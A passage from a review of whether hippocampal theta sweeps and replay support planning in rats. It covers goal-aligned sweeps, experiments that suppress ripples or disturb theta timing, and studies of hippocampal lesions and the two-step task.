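Yu and colleagues compared sweeps from the last five seconds of each wait, 24,200 before correct choices and 7,938 before errors. A choice was correct if the rat stepped onto the platform nearer the goal. Rats made more errors far from the goal, where their sweeps were also better aligned with it, so the researchers corrected for distance. After the correction, sweeps were better aligned with the goal before correct choices than before errors (P = 0.031). Matching the trials for distance gave a similar result (P = 0.014).

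Both tests used one value per rat and were one-sided. A two-sided test would double the first P-value to about 0.06. A separate model of individual sweeps, which allowed for differences between rats, gave a consistent result, but having thousands of sweeps does not compensate for having only five rats. Attention or a clearer memory could also explain both the neural difference and the better choice, as with reactivation before correct choices on the W-track.

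Sweep direction did not correlate significantly with the direction the rat later moved or faced. Yu and colleagues conclude that the sweeps are not just a sign of planned movements. The finding also limits what kind of plan the sweeps could represent, since they didn't indicate the next step. But during the wait, the rat did not know which platforms would rise, so it had no specific step to plan.

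To see whether the result held in other data, Yu and colleagues reanalysed the open-arena recordings in which Pfeiffer and Foster had found replay of paths home. The four rats produced 85,210 sweeps while running. During trips home, sweeps again lined up better with the goal than with the direction of movement. Sweeps were also biased towards home while the rats searched for milk elsewhere, but about half as strongly.

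The effect on any single sweep was small. A sweep's alignment can be measured as the cosine of its angle to the goal, where 1 means straight towards the goal and 0 means no alignment. In the fitted model, the average alignment is about 0.07 during searches and 0.16 during trips home. Individual sweeps therefore pointed in many directions, and a large number are needed to reveal the goal.

### Why a direction is not a route

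On the Honeycomb maze, a sweep towards the goal crosses lowered platforms, so the rat could not follow it. The sweep is a vector that gives the direction of the goal and perhaps its distance, since sweeps were longer when the goal was further away. It is not a route, because a route would have to specify a series of places that the rat could reach in turn.

The sweeps that Yu and colleagues related to correct choices occurred before the rat could see its two options, so they cannot have been a comparison of those two platforms. A vector to the goal could still help once the platforms rose. If $\alpha_i$ is the angle between the directions of the goal and platform $i$, the rat could choose the platform with the larger $\cos\alpha_i$. If one platform is 30 degrees from the direction of the goal and the other is 90 degrees from it, the values are 0.87 and 0, so the rat should take the first.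 But some process has to compare the platforms after they appear, and that process need not take place in the hippocampus.

The rule fails when a wall blocks the direct path to the goal. If the only gap in the wall is behind the rat, heading toward the goal leads it into the wall. In the maze with changing barriers, replay bent around such obstacles, but neither maze that Yu and colleagues analysed had walls between the rat and the goal. Nakano and colleagues point out a similar problem on the M-maze. As the rat runs up the central arm, the reward wells at the ends of the side arms lie behind it, so a vector to the goal would point away from the only route there.

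### Adding a goal to an alternating network

Yu and colleagues explain their findings by adding a goal to an existing model of side-to-side sweeps, like the one in *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation*. Their model contains a ring of direction cells, each with a preferred direction $\psi_i$. Cells with similar preferences excite one another, and inhibition across the whole ring keeps the activity gathered in one bump. The input $h_i$ to each cell changes as

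$$\tau\frac{dh_i}{dt}=-h_i+\sum_j J_{ij}f(h_j)-a_i+I_i^{\text{rat}}+I_i^{\text{goal}}$$

where $f(h_j)$ is the firing of cell $j$ and $J_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to cell $i$. The term $I_i^{\text{rat}}$ favours the direction of the rat itself and rises and falls with theta. The adaptation term $a_i$ builds up slowly while a cell fires and then holds it back:

$$\tau_a\frac{da_i}{dt}=-a_i+m f(h_i)$$

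Adaptation pushes the bump away from cells that have just been active. Without a goal input, the bump swings from side to side, and the place cells that it drives produce alternating sweeps. The goal input favours cells whose preferred direction is close to $\varphi$, the direction of the goal:

$$I_i^{\text{goal}}=A\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\psi_i-\varphi|^2}{4\gamma^2}\right)$$

With this term, the simulated sweeps point mainly towards the goal, even when the rat is moving another way.

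Yu and colleagues also tested predictions from the model. If sweeps run towards a goal behind the rat, place cells should fire progressively later in the theta cycle as the rat moves away, instead of progressively earlier as usual. The recordings showed this reversal, although the relation between timing and distance was very weak.

The goal input lets the same network produce both side-to-side sweeps and sweeps towards a remembered place. Alternation and adaptation alone would not keep sweeps pointing towards the goal when the rat faces another way. But the modellers supplied the direction of the goal, so the network does not work out where to go. Yu and colleagues suggest that in the brain this signal might come from the retrosplenial or medial prefrontal cortex. If so, the sweeps would reflect a goal already selected elsewhere in the brain.

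Neither version explains everything that theta activity can represent. Nakano and colleagues describe newer recordings in which theta activity represented remote locations and changed with the task's rules and rewards. A straight sweep from the rat's position would not easily reach those locations.

### Places or actions

A sweep towards the goal could represent a place to reach or an action to take. The second possibility needs testing because Zutshi and colleagues (2025) linked hippocampal activity to action plans. On the Honeycomb maze, sweeps kept pointing to the same location in the room while the rat turned around, although the turn it needed to face the goal kept changing. This is evidence that sweeps represent a place rather than a command to turn left or right.

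Slower hippocampal activity does depend on what the animal is about to do. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* compared the average firing of 25 groups of cells in six rats before the rats took one of four routes. Two of the routes led to the same goal, but the firing before these two was no more similar than expected by chance. The firing therefore depended on the coming route, not the destination. Because it differed between routes, an analyst could still use it to predict where the rat would end up, so successfully predicting a destination is not necessarily evidence of a goal representation.

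In *Rhythmic coordination and ensemble dynamics in the hippocampal-prefrontal network*, rats sampled an odour that told them which arm to choose. Some CA1 cells fired differently during sampling depending on the choice, and this activity was independent of where the same cells fired on the maze. The hippocampus can therefore represent a choice separately from a place. This experiment does not show that individual theta sweeps represent choices this way. To show that, a rat would have to reach the same goal from the same spot by different actions on different trials, and the sweeps would have to change with the action.

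### How sweeps might shape replay

Yu and colleagues also found 537 replay events on the Honeycomb maze while the rats were still and at least 50 centimetres from the goal. The replayed paths tended to lead towards the goal, whichever way the rat faced. The rats had not been able to run these direct paths, so the replays were not simply repeats of their earlier movements.

Yu and colleagues suggest that sweeps shape later replay. When place cells with neighbouring fields fire in quick succession during a sweep, the connections between them may strengthen, and replay could then join several sweeps into a longer path. Replay would therefore consolidate paths from earlier sweeps, including paths the rat never took. This might explain why replay in the eight-arm maze lagged behind the rats' choices, since connections formed during sweeps to an old goal could persist after the goal changed. The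 Honeycomb recordings cannot be used to test this explanation, because the goal stayed the same throughout the sessions that supplied the replay events.

Nakano and colleagues consider nearly the opposite view, in which theta activity helps to store memories and replay retrieves them. The evidence for this view comes partly from experiments that disturbed the theta rhythm. Recording theta sweeps and replay in the same rats while the goal moves within a session would help to decide between the two views. If sweeps support the current choice and replay maintains the map, sweeps should shift to the new goal within a few trials, while replay continues to favour the old one.

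## What happens when ripples, replay or theta timing are altered

Recordings alone cannot show whether replay or theta sweeps influence a rat's next choice, so experimenters have to alter the activity and see whether behaviour changes. Most have suppressed ripples, lengthened them or disturbed the timing of theta, and these methods affect hippocampal activity regardless of which path it represents. A direct test of planning needs a content-specific intervention, one that changes which path or goal the hippocampus represents.

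### Suppressing awake ripples

Experimenters suppress a ripple by detecting it as it begins and immediately sending an electrical pulse to the ventral hippocampal commissure, a bundle of fibres that connects the two hippocampi. Jadhav and colleagues (2012) suppressed awake ripples while rats learned to alternate on a W-track. *The 9th annual computational and systems neuroscience (cosyne) meeting*, a conference report, describes a marked deficit in spatial working memory and no discernible effect on reference memory. The rats had trouble with outbound trials, from the centre to a side arm, but learned inbound trials as well as other rats did.

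Planning could explain this result, because only the outbound trials require a choice between arms. But a rat also has to remember the last arm it visited. If ripples help maintain that memory, suppressing them would cause the same errors. Learning to alternate takes days, so the rats might instead have failed to consolidate what they learned in each session. All three explanations predict normal inbound trials.

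In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) tested rats that already knew the rules but had to remember new places. In the first task, five rats collected food from four arms of an eight-arm maze, chosen at random for each trial, and then had to visit the other four without an error. On a third of the trials, the experimenters used pulses of stimulation to suppress ripples throughout. On some of the others, they gave the same pulse 150 to 250 milliseconds after detecting a ripple, to control for effects of the stimulation itself.

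The rats completed 68% of trials without an error when immediate pulses suppressed ripples, 73% when the pulses came late and 72% without pulses. These differences are not significant, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If we treat trials as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between immediate and late pulses runs from about 15 percentage points worse with immediate pulses to 5 points better.

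In the second task, the same four arms contained food for a whole day and the rats had 25 trials to learn them. On the last ten trials, they averaged 4.42 visits to collect the four rewards with suppression and 4.32 with late pulses. There was no sign of an effect in a third task either.

Trained rats therefore seem able to remember recent locations and choose the next arm without intact awake ripples. This is evidence against the ideas that ripples support planning at decision time or maintain a short-term memory. Deceuninck and Kloosterman propose that awake replay affects behaviour gradually, over more than an hour, which would fit either consolidation or background planning.

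The evidence against planning is weaker than it seems. The disrupting pulse comes after the ripple has begun, so the start of a replay can still occur, and replays without ripples are unaffected. A radial maze also requires little route planning, since every arm is one step from the centre. None of these experiments suppressed ripples in rats that had to find their way around a new barrier.

### Ripples in sleep and longer ripples

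Girardeau and colleagues (2009) and Ego-Stengel and Wilson (2010) suppressed ripples while rats slept or rested after training, which impaired the rats' spatial learning. Rats don't make choices while asleep, so this effect fits consolidation or background planning but not planning at decision time.

Sleep ripples may not be necessary for every kind of spatial memory. *Optogenetically Blocking Sharp Wave Ripple Events in Sleep Does Not Interfere* reports that stable place maps still formed in CA1 when experimenters blocked ripples during sleep. *Recognition of post-learning alteration of hippocampal ripples by convolutional neural network* found that mice used to model Alzheimer's disease had half the usual rate of ripples but could still recognise which arms of a maze contained food.

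When Fernandez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) lengthened awake ripples, rats learned a spatial alternation task faster. According to *Differential ripple propagation along the hippocampal longitudinal axis*, shortening ripples impaired working memory, and long ripples are naturally more common in new places and in tasks that demand memory. The improvement is valuable evidence because almost any disturbance of the brain can make a rat perform worse, but few side effects would make it learn faster.

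The result still doesn't favour planning over memory. Replay on the long track had a median speed of about 8 metres a second, at which it can cover 0.8 metres during a 100-millisecond ripple and 1.6 metres during a 200-millisecond one. A rat could use the extra distance to look further along a possible route. But a longer replay also reactivates more of a remembered path, which in Zhou and colleagues' model would strengthen the memory. Lengthening ripples did not determine which path the rats replayed, so it could have helped in either way.

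### Silencing CA1 before a choice

Planning at decision time should depend on activity just before the choice. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) silenced CA1 during that period. Each day, rats found food in one of six sand-filled wells in a square arena, and 90 minutes later they had to return to the same well. In the "allocentric" version of the task, they started from different sides of the arena and needed a map of the room. In the "egocentric" version, they started from the same box all day and could repeat the same movements.

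The experimenters first imaged calcium, a slow indicator of firing, in CA1 cells. In the ten seconds before a rat left the start box, cells with place fields at the correct well were more active before correct choices than before errors. On the first trial of the day, when the rats could not know where the food was, activity in the box favoured the well that the rat then visited first. A memory of that day's reward cannot explain this match, but a decision made elsewhere in the brain could.

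In other rats, the experimenters used light to silence CA1 while the animal was in the start box. This made choices less accurate in the allocentric version (P < 0.001) but had no effect in the egocentric one. Control rats, whose cells did not respond to the light, were unaffected. The allocentric rats still did better than chance, and silencing CA1 for the whole trial did not reduce their accuracy significantly more than silencing it only in the box (P = 0.12).

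The light came on at a set stage of the trial, regardless of whether a ripple had occurred or which path the activity represented. It reduced ripples in anaesthetised rats, but it also suppressed most other firing in CA1. The abstract of the 2025 preprint, *Hippocampal reactivation of planned trajectories is required for effective goal choice*, opened with the question of whether replay reflects only past experience or also future plans. The published abstract does not mention replay, and Gobbo and colleagues say their imaging was too slow to detect replay sequences, so their findings cannot be extended to replay.

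The experiment shows that a rat navigating by a map needs CA1 in the pause before it sets out. It may need CA1 to plan, or to work out where it is. The experimenters disoriented the rats before putting them in the box, so a rat in the allocentric version first had to work out which side of the arena it was on, and silencing CA1 might have prevented this. A general loss of memory is a less likely explanation, because rats in the egocentric version also had to remember something about that day's well.

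### Disturbing the timing of theta

If theta sweeps support choices, disrupting them should impair behaviour even when replay is intact. Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*. They used light to activate inhibitory cells in the medial septum, a region that helps to pace theta. They timed the pulses to a chosen phase of the theta cycle and delivered them only while the rat was away from the reward wells. Theta weakened and the order of firing within its cycles broke down, but the measured place fields stayed much the same.

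Four rats received this stimulation while they learned a new W-track, during the first and last thirds of each session. The comparison group had eight rats, four of them from an earlier study. The stimulated rats were less accurate on outbound trials (P = 0.01), and they returned to the arm they had just left about as often as expected by chance. The difference on inbound trials was not significant (P = 0.126). Jadhav and colleagues found the same pattern when they suppressed ripples, but in this experiment ripples during pauses were as frequent and as long as in the control rats, and replay moved at a similar speed.

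Replay is therefore not enough for learning this task. Replay also seemed to survive without normal sweeps, which may weaken the suggestion by Yu and colleagues that sweeps shape later replay. But Joshi and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023) in which stimulating the entorhinal cortex during running disrupted both theta sequences and the replay that followed, and the rats were slower to learn efficient routes between rewards. The entorhinal cortex can influence replay directly, which might explain why the results differ.

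*eLife*'s reviewers judged the evidence in the theta experiment incomplete. One reviewer pointed out that the measure used to show intact replay could count activity that stayed in one place or zigzagged, so it might miss a loss of orderly paths. Another noted that the analysis covered only pauses on the track and that the stimulated septal cells also affect other regions. In a provisional reply, the researchers reported that ripples in the rest box were also normal in rate and length, but the researchers had not finished analysing what those ripples represented. The original place-field analysis had included only 35 cells from the stimulated rats on the linear track. The researchers relaxed its criteria and again found no significant change.

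A third reviewer suggested that the rats had a working-memory problem rather than a learning problem. A rat that has forgotten which arm it last visited cannot choose the right one, however well it plans. Testing the rats with the light off might have helped distinguish the two problems, but their sweeps remained disturbed during the middle third of each session, when there was no stimulation. Near the junction, decoded positions still reached as far ahead of the rat as in controls, but less regularly. The rats may therefore have had access to the places ahead, but not at the right times for learning or choosing.

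### Producing remote representations on demand

Planning also requires an animal to represent distant places when this would be useful. Two experiments tested whether rats can do this, by rewarding them when their neural activity represented such places.

In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder to read rats' positions from hippocampal activity as the rats ran on a treadmill to visible goals in a virtual arena. They then disconnected the treadmill and moved each rat through the arena according to its decoded position. Three rats reached the goals this way in 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds when running. A fourth rat failed to learn. In a second task, the rat stayed at the centre and moved a virtual object to the goal by representing the goal's location, sometimes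 keeping the object there for many seconds without moving the treadmill.

The rats' paths were much more direct than if the activity had wandered at random. But the goals were visible, and the decoder combined activity over at least 1.5 seconds, far longer than a typical replay. Performance in the second task was the same when the experimenters removed all population bursts, the events in which replay usually occurs. Lai and colleagues say it is unknown whether animals can control replay.

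In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) tested six rats without a visible goal. The rats stayed near a central port, from which they could not see the ends of two arms. When their hippocampal activity represented the end of the target arm, a tone sounded and they could collect milk at the port. The target arm changed every three days. Representations of its end were about twice as common as in sessions where the rats earned milk by turning their heads.

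The rats learned to represent a distant place, but mostly without replaying a route to it. Only 6% to 11% of the remote representations occurred in ripples, and training did not reliably increase these. Most of the others occurred outside ripples while the rat was still. Between 65% and 75% of the rewarded representations showed only the end of the arm or jumped straight to it, while 1% to 4% traced a path along the arm.

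Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2024) reported in *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats* that training can change how often replay occurs. Coulter and colleagues' results suggest that the content of replay is harder to control, which agrees with Frank's view of replay as a memory process. However, a rat might replay useful routes even if it can't do so for a reward. Both experiments rewarded the representation itself, so neither tested whether rats use such representations to choose between options.

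### Replacing one path with another

*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a content-specific test. The researchers identified place cells for important locations in a virtual environment and activated a small number of them with light. This biased the animals' behaviour in a spatial memory task, which is direct evidence that place-cell activity can influence what an animal does. But activating the cells for a location might make an animal behave as if it were already there. To test planning, the experimenter would have to activate cells representing a path to somewhere else while the animal was deciding where to go.

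Suppose a rat pauses at a junction where both arms contain food it likes. A decoder reads each replay as it begins, and the experimenter interrupts it and activates place cells in the order of a path down one of the arms. A coin toss decides whether this path leads left or right, so the stimulation is otherwise the same. The effect on the next choice is

$$\Delta=P(\text{right}\mid\text{right path inserted})-P(\text{right}\mid\text{left path inserted})$$

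If replay helps plan the next move, $\Delta$ should be above zero. Habit, reward history and avoidance of the last arm cannot produce this result, because the coin toss makes the inserted path independent of all three. If replay only preserves memories, $\Delta$ should be zero, though the rat might remember the inserted path better later. If replay updates values for later use, the main effect should be on later choices, so the experimenter would need to measure those too.

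A positive $\Delta$ could also mean that the inserted path acts as a command to move. To test this, the experimenter could feed the rat one of the two foods until the rat no longer wanted it, then insert the path to that food. A rat that uses the path to evaluate its options should not follow it, but a rat that receives it as a command should go there anyway. Similarly, if the rat is evaluating its options, inserting a path to a place where it has received a shock should make it choose the other arm.

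Decoding the replay quickly enough is difficult but may be possible. The decoder Coulter and colleagues used updated its estimate every 6 milliseconds, with a delay of about 30 milliseconds, and averaged activity over another 30 before it triggered a reward. By then, more than half of a 100-millisecond replay would be over, but most of a 300-millisecond replay would remain. Inserting a path is harder, because the experimenter has to activate the right cells in the right order within a fraction of a second.

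Replacing only some of the replays would also weaken the effect. If the method worked on 30% of trials and shifted the choice by 40 percentage points on those trials, $\Delta$ would be only 12 points. Detecting a difference that small at three standard errors would take about 300 trials with each path. An easier first step, which would not require writing in a new path, would be to suppress only the replays of one arm and, in control sessions, the same number of replays of the other. If rats chose an arm less often when its replays were suppressed, that would show that the content of replay matters to the choice.

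## Goal-directed action after hippocampal damage

Researchers can also destroy or silence the hippocampus and test whether the animal can still pursue a particular outcome. This is a cruder test than replacing one replayed path with another, because it removes theta sweeps, place cells and many memories along with replay. Any of these losses could cause an impairment. But if the animal still does well, hippocampal replay can't have been necessary for what it did.

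### Two tests of goal-directed action

A rat can press a lever out of habit, so pressing alone doesn't show that it has a goal. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* defines an action as goal-directed if the animal knows what the action leads to and wants that outcome when it chooses. Many experiments test this with levers rather than mazes, because a rat in a maze may approach a place where it has found food without knowing that its own actions bring the food.

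In outcome devaluation, a rat learns to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenter lets it fill up on one of the two and then offers both levers. A rat that knows which lever gives which food, and how much it currently wants each, will mostly press the lever for the other food. The levers deliver nothing during the test, because otherwise a rat that had filled up on pellets could discover that it no longer wanted them and adjust without remembering what each lever did.

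Contingency degradation tests whether the rat knows that its action makes a difference. For an action $A$ and an outcome $O$, the difference is

$$\Delta P = P(O\mid A)-P(O\mid \text{no }A)$$

Suppose a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which the rat presses, and never otherwise, so that $\Delta P$ is 0.05. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets in 5% of the seconds without a press. Now $\Delta P$ is zero, although pellets follow presses as often as before. A rat sensitive to the change will press this lever less and keep pressing the other one, whose food it still has to earn. If the rat has learned only that pellets follow presses, it has no reason to press less.

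### Damage to cells and damage to fibres

In *The role of the hippocampus in instrumental conditioning*, Corbit and Balleine (2000) gave rats both tests. They used electric current to destroy the dorsal (upper) part of the hippocampus in some rats and gave others sham surgery. Both groups learned to press two levers for different foods, and after eating their fill of one food, both pressed its lever less than the other. But when they degraded the contingency for one lever, only the sham group pressed that lever less. Corbit and Balleine concluded that the lesions impaired the rats' ability to represent the causal relationship between an action and its consequences.

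Electric current also destroys nerve fibres that pass through the hippocampus. Corbit, Ostlund and Balleine (2002), in *Sensitivity to Instrumental Contingency Degradation Is Mediated by the Entorhinal Cortex*, therefore compared electrolytic lesions with excitotoxic ones, which kill cells but spare most passing fibres. They attribute sensitivity to contingency to the entorhinal cortex and the fibres it sends through the dorsal hippocampus. On this reading, the rats in the first study failed because the current had cut these fibres, and the loss of hippocampal cells may not have mattered. The damage to fibres doesn't complicate the devaluation result, because the rats passed that test after losing both the cells and the fibres.

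The hippocampus may still contribute to the contingency test through its ventral (lower) part. *A hippocampo-cortical pathway detects changes in the validity of an action* reports that temporarily inhibiting the ventral hippocampus, but not the dorsal, made animals less sensitive to degradation. Free food makes the test box a predictor of food, and an animal that learns this can work out that pressing the lever adds nothing. Inhibiting connections from the ventral hippocampus to the medial prefrontal cortex impaired both sensitivity to degradation and learning that the box predicted food. A rat that fails the contingency test may therefore know what it wants and which lever provides it, but not have learned that the box predicts food.

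### A role that fades within a week

The lesioned rats had trained for several days with the same foods on the same levers. In *Goal-directed actions transiently depend on dorsal hippocampus*, Bradfield, Leung and colleagues (2020) asked whether the dorsal hippocampus matters only when rats have just learned which lever gives which food. Their rats pressed both levers for the same sweet solution for five days, then had one day when one lever gave pellets and the other sucrose. Before that day's session, ten rats received muscimol, which silences neurons, in the dorsal hippocampus. In the devaluation test they pressed both levers equally, while nine rats given saline favoured the lever for the food they still wanted. Muscimol just before the test had the same effect in other rats, so the dorsal hippocampus seems to matter both for learning which lever gives which food and for using that knowledge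 soon afterwards.

In the next experiment, the researchers gave CA1 cells an artificial receptor that quiets them when a particular drug is present. The comparison groups had the receptor without the drug, the drug without the receptor, or the receptor in the neighbouring region CA2. After one or two days of training, only the six rats with quieted CA1 cells failed the devaluation test. After four more days, every group passed.

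This result helps to reconcile the inactivation experiments with the earlier lesion studies. Muscimol in the hippocampus makes rats move around less, whereas lesions leave their activity unchanged or even increase it (Wang, 2015). But Bradfield and colleagues used the same method in both tests, so such differences between temporary and permanent damage cannot explain why the effect disappeared. The normal devaluation result in Corbit and Balleine's rats now looks more like evidence about well-established actions than about goal-directed action in general.

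Goal-directed action may stop depending on the hippocampus with time alone. Silencing the dorsal hippocampus impaired rats tested the day after one or two days of training (P = 0.039), but had no detectable effect in rats that waited a week without further training before the test. In the other experiments, more training always took more days, so the passage of time might also explain the apparent effect of training.

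The evidence that the hippocampus's role ends completely is limited. Only five rats had silenced CA1 cells in the test after further training, and the researchers calculated that even slightly larger groups would have had a 65% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also analysed the immediate and delayed tests as separate experiments, so they did not directly test whether the effect of silencing differed between them.

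A change of surroundings had the same effect as silencing the hippocampus. Soon after learning, rats with intact brains failed the devaluation test if they took it in a box with different walls, floor and smell, although they had been in that box before. They passed in either box after six days of training with the two foods, or after a week's delay. The hippocampus may therefore provide the context a rat needs to retrieve a new memory, which wouldn't require simulating the result of pressing each lever. Bradfield and colleagues leave open whether the impairment is in memory or in the decision itself.

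They also point out that the dorsal hippocampus's fading role fits systems consolidation. Replay during sleep might drive this process, but they did not record or alter replay. Suppressing the rats' ripples during the week's delay could test the idea. If replay makes the memory independent of the hippocampus, these rats should still need their dorsal hippocampus at the end of the week.

### Where the goal might be

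If a rat without a working dorsal hippocampus still avoids the lever for a food it no longer wants, other parts of its brain must retain and use what it has learned about the lever and the food. *Goal-Directed Action Is Initially Impaired in a hAPP-J20 Mouse Model* lists regions where damage or silencing impairs goal-directed lever pressing even after many days of training. These include the posterior dorsomedial striatum, the prelimbic cortex and the basolateral amygdala. To the researchers' knowledge, dorsal CA1 is the only region whose contribution fades with further training.

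Damage elsewhere in the brain can also affect how animals use the value of an outcome without affecting their knowledge of how to get it. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning*, rats with these lesions were less sensitive to devaluation, but only when no food arrived during the test. In a second experiment, they showed no deficit in knowing which action produced which food. Since they could adjust when the food was present, they seem to have had trouble remembering its new value.

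### Losing the map

Spatial tasks suggest a very different role for the hippocampus. In 1982, Morris and colleagues trained rats to escape from a pool of cloudy water by finding a platform hidden just below the surface. Rats with hippocampal lesions were badly impaired at this, but they could swim to a visible platform. They still wanted to escape and knew that a platform would let them, but when it was hidden they couldn't use its position in the room to find it.

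This impairment also differs from the one in the contingency test. Burwell, Saddoris and colleagues damaged the entorhinal, perirhinal and postrhinal cortices, separately and together. The rats learned the water maze normally but were consistently worse at learning to fear a place where they had received shocks. The entorhinal cortex may therefore matter for linking an environment with an outcome, even in animals that can still navigate.

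A rat can also reach food without a map by repeating a turn. In 1996, Packard and McGaugh trained rats to run from one arm of a cross-shaped maze to food in a side arm, then started them from the opposite arm. A rat that had learned the place would go to the same side arm as before, while a rat that had learned the response would repeat its usual turn and end up in the other side arm. Most rats went to the place after eight days of training and repeated the turn after sixteen. Silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the place on the eighth day but had no effect on the sixteenth. Silencing the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, made the rats go to the place again on the sixteenth day, so they still knew where the food was.

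*The Complex Nature of Hippocampal-Striatal Interactions in Spatial Navigation* calls this division between hippocampus and dorsal striatum a classic distinction, but argues that the two can cooperate in some circumstances. The hippocampus became less important over time in both Packard and McGaugh's experiment and the lever experiments, though apparently for different reasons. Packard and McGaugh's rats had switched to a habit, whereas Bradfield and colleagues' rats still chose according to which food they wanted.

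A rat that has lost its map of a maze can also appear to have lost its goal. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* reports that rats navigating by place took the current value of the food into account, while rats repeating a response did not. If hippocampal damage forces a rat to rely on responses, the rat may keep running to food it no longer wants. An experimenter who tested devaluation only in that maze might conclude that the hippocampus stored the goal, even though the rat could still avoid the same food when choosing between two levers.

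The dorsal hippocampus seems to help with finding an efficient path to a goal, while the intermediate hippocampus, further down, may help to connect places with what they are worth. In *Differential functions of the dorsal and intermediate regions of the hippocampus*, rats moved through a virtual arena with a higher-value and a lower-value zone. With the dorsal region silenced, the rats still headed towards the better zone, but they aimed less precisely and took less direct paths. Silencing the intermediate region severely impaired their aim as they set off, and they travelled rather aimlessly.

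### The two-step task

The best evidence that the dorsal hippocampus supports planning outside a maze comes from *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2017). Rats repeatedly chose between two ports, A and B. Choosing A made a left outcome port available on 80% of trials and a right one on the other 20%, and choosing B did the reverse. The rat then had to poke its nose into whichever outcome port was available. One outcome port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped at unpredictable times.

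The occasional uncommon transitions make it possible to tell planning from habit. Suppose the rat begins with no idea which outcome port is better. It chooses A, gets the uncommon transition to the right and finds water there. The right port is now 80% likely to be the better one, so the chance of water there is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, compared with 32% on the left. If the ports don't swap before the next trial, the chances of water after each choice are

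$$P(\text{water}\mid A)=0.8\times0.32+0.2\times0.68\approx0.39$$

$$P(\text{water}\mid B)=0.2\times0.32+0.8\times0.68\approx0.61$$

A rat that uses a world model should switch to B, although A has just led to a reward. A rat that simply repeats rewarded choices should stay with A. The two strategies also differ after an uncommon transition without water:

| Last trial | Using a world model | Repeating rewarded choices |
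|---|---|---|
| Common transition, water | Stay | Stay |
| Uncommon transition, water | Switch | Stay |
| Common transition, no water | Switch | Switch |
| Uncommon transition, no water | Stay | Switch |

Trained rats mostly behaved like planners. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, muscimol in either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that helps represent value, reduced their use of a world model. Unlike in the lever experiments, the hippocampus mattered here even after extensive training, possibly because the better port kept changing and the rats could never settle on one choice.

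Long training also makes the result harder to interpret, because a rat could learn a fixed rule such as "after water on the left, choose A". A set of such rules, one for each outcome, would produce the same behaviour as planning but would not require a world model. The rat would only need to remember where it had last looked for water and whether it had found any, and silencing the hippocampus might disrupt that memory.

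A rat that uses a world model still has to learn which port is currently better before it can choose well. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* uses the same task to separate learning from choice, and attributes the value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex to learning. The overall drop in planning after muscimol in the hippocampus cannot show whether learning or choice depended on the hippocampus.

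### Planning in people with hippocampal damage

*Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory* (Vikbladh et al., 2019) compared healthy people with patients who had lost part of the hippocampus in surgery to remove the front of a temporal lobe. Both groups did a two-step planning task and a place-memory test. The patients planned less and relied less on the boundaries of the environment to remember locations. Their planning impairment was related to the amount of damage to the right hippocampus, even after the researchers controlled for total lesion size.

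Among the healthy participants, those who planned more also relied more on boundaries. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* reports that general intelligence did not explain this link, which was weaker in the patients. The simplest explanation is that both tasks use the same hippocampal map, which represents a space in one task and where each choice leads in the other. Losing such a map would impair planning even if the patients knew exactly what they wanted.

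In *Real-space navigation in patients with focal epilepsy*, people with temporal lobe epilepsy had particular trouble with new routes. Those with epilepsy on the right side spent longer at crossroads and took fewer shortcuts than healthy people. This is consistent with the link to right hippocampal damage, although epilepsy can also affect other regions.

The two-step task doesn't always reveal planning, even in healthy people. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of planning on this task in patients or controls, although the patients were impaired at planning in a more complex board game. A normal score on the two-step task is therefore weak evidence that a patient can plan normally.

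### Separating the goal from the map

A maze experiment could separate the two kinds of loss if some places never contained food. For example, two arms of an eight-arm maze could contain pellets and two sugar, with the other four always empty. After the rat has eaten its fill of pellets, the experimenter silences its hippocampus and records which arm it enters first. With either loss, the rat should choose pellets as often as sugar. If it has lost track of what it wants but kept the map, it should still avoid the empty arms. If it has lost the map, it should choose at random and enter an empty arm half the time. In that case, signs at the entrances that the rat had already learned to link with each food should restore its preference for sugar.

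Even a clear loss of the goal in this experiment wouldn't implicate replay, because silencing the hippocampus stops much more than replay. Normal behaviour is informative only if the task might need replay. A rat doesn't have to plan a route to reach a lever a few steps away, and rats with hippocampal damage can run the linear track that Golipour and colleagues used.

Destroying the hippocampus also doesn't remove every kind of replay. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026), in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, trained mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order. When the mice later slept, cells in the dorsal striatum fired in much the same order as they had during the task, in events that lasted around 100 to 400 milliseconds. The content of these events predicted later improvement, and every feature of replay that the researchers measured remained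 after the hippocampus was completely destroyed on both sides. These were sequences of practised movements, so the result doesn't show that the striatum can replay a route to a remembered place. But a rat without a hippocampus that presses the right lever might still benefit from replay of its actions elsewhere in the brain.

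## Planned routes and targets decoded from artificial agents

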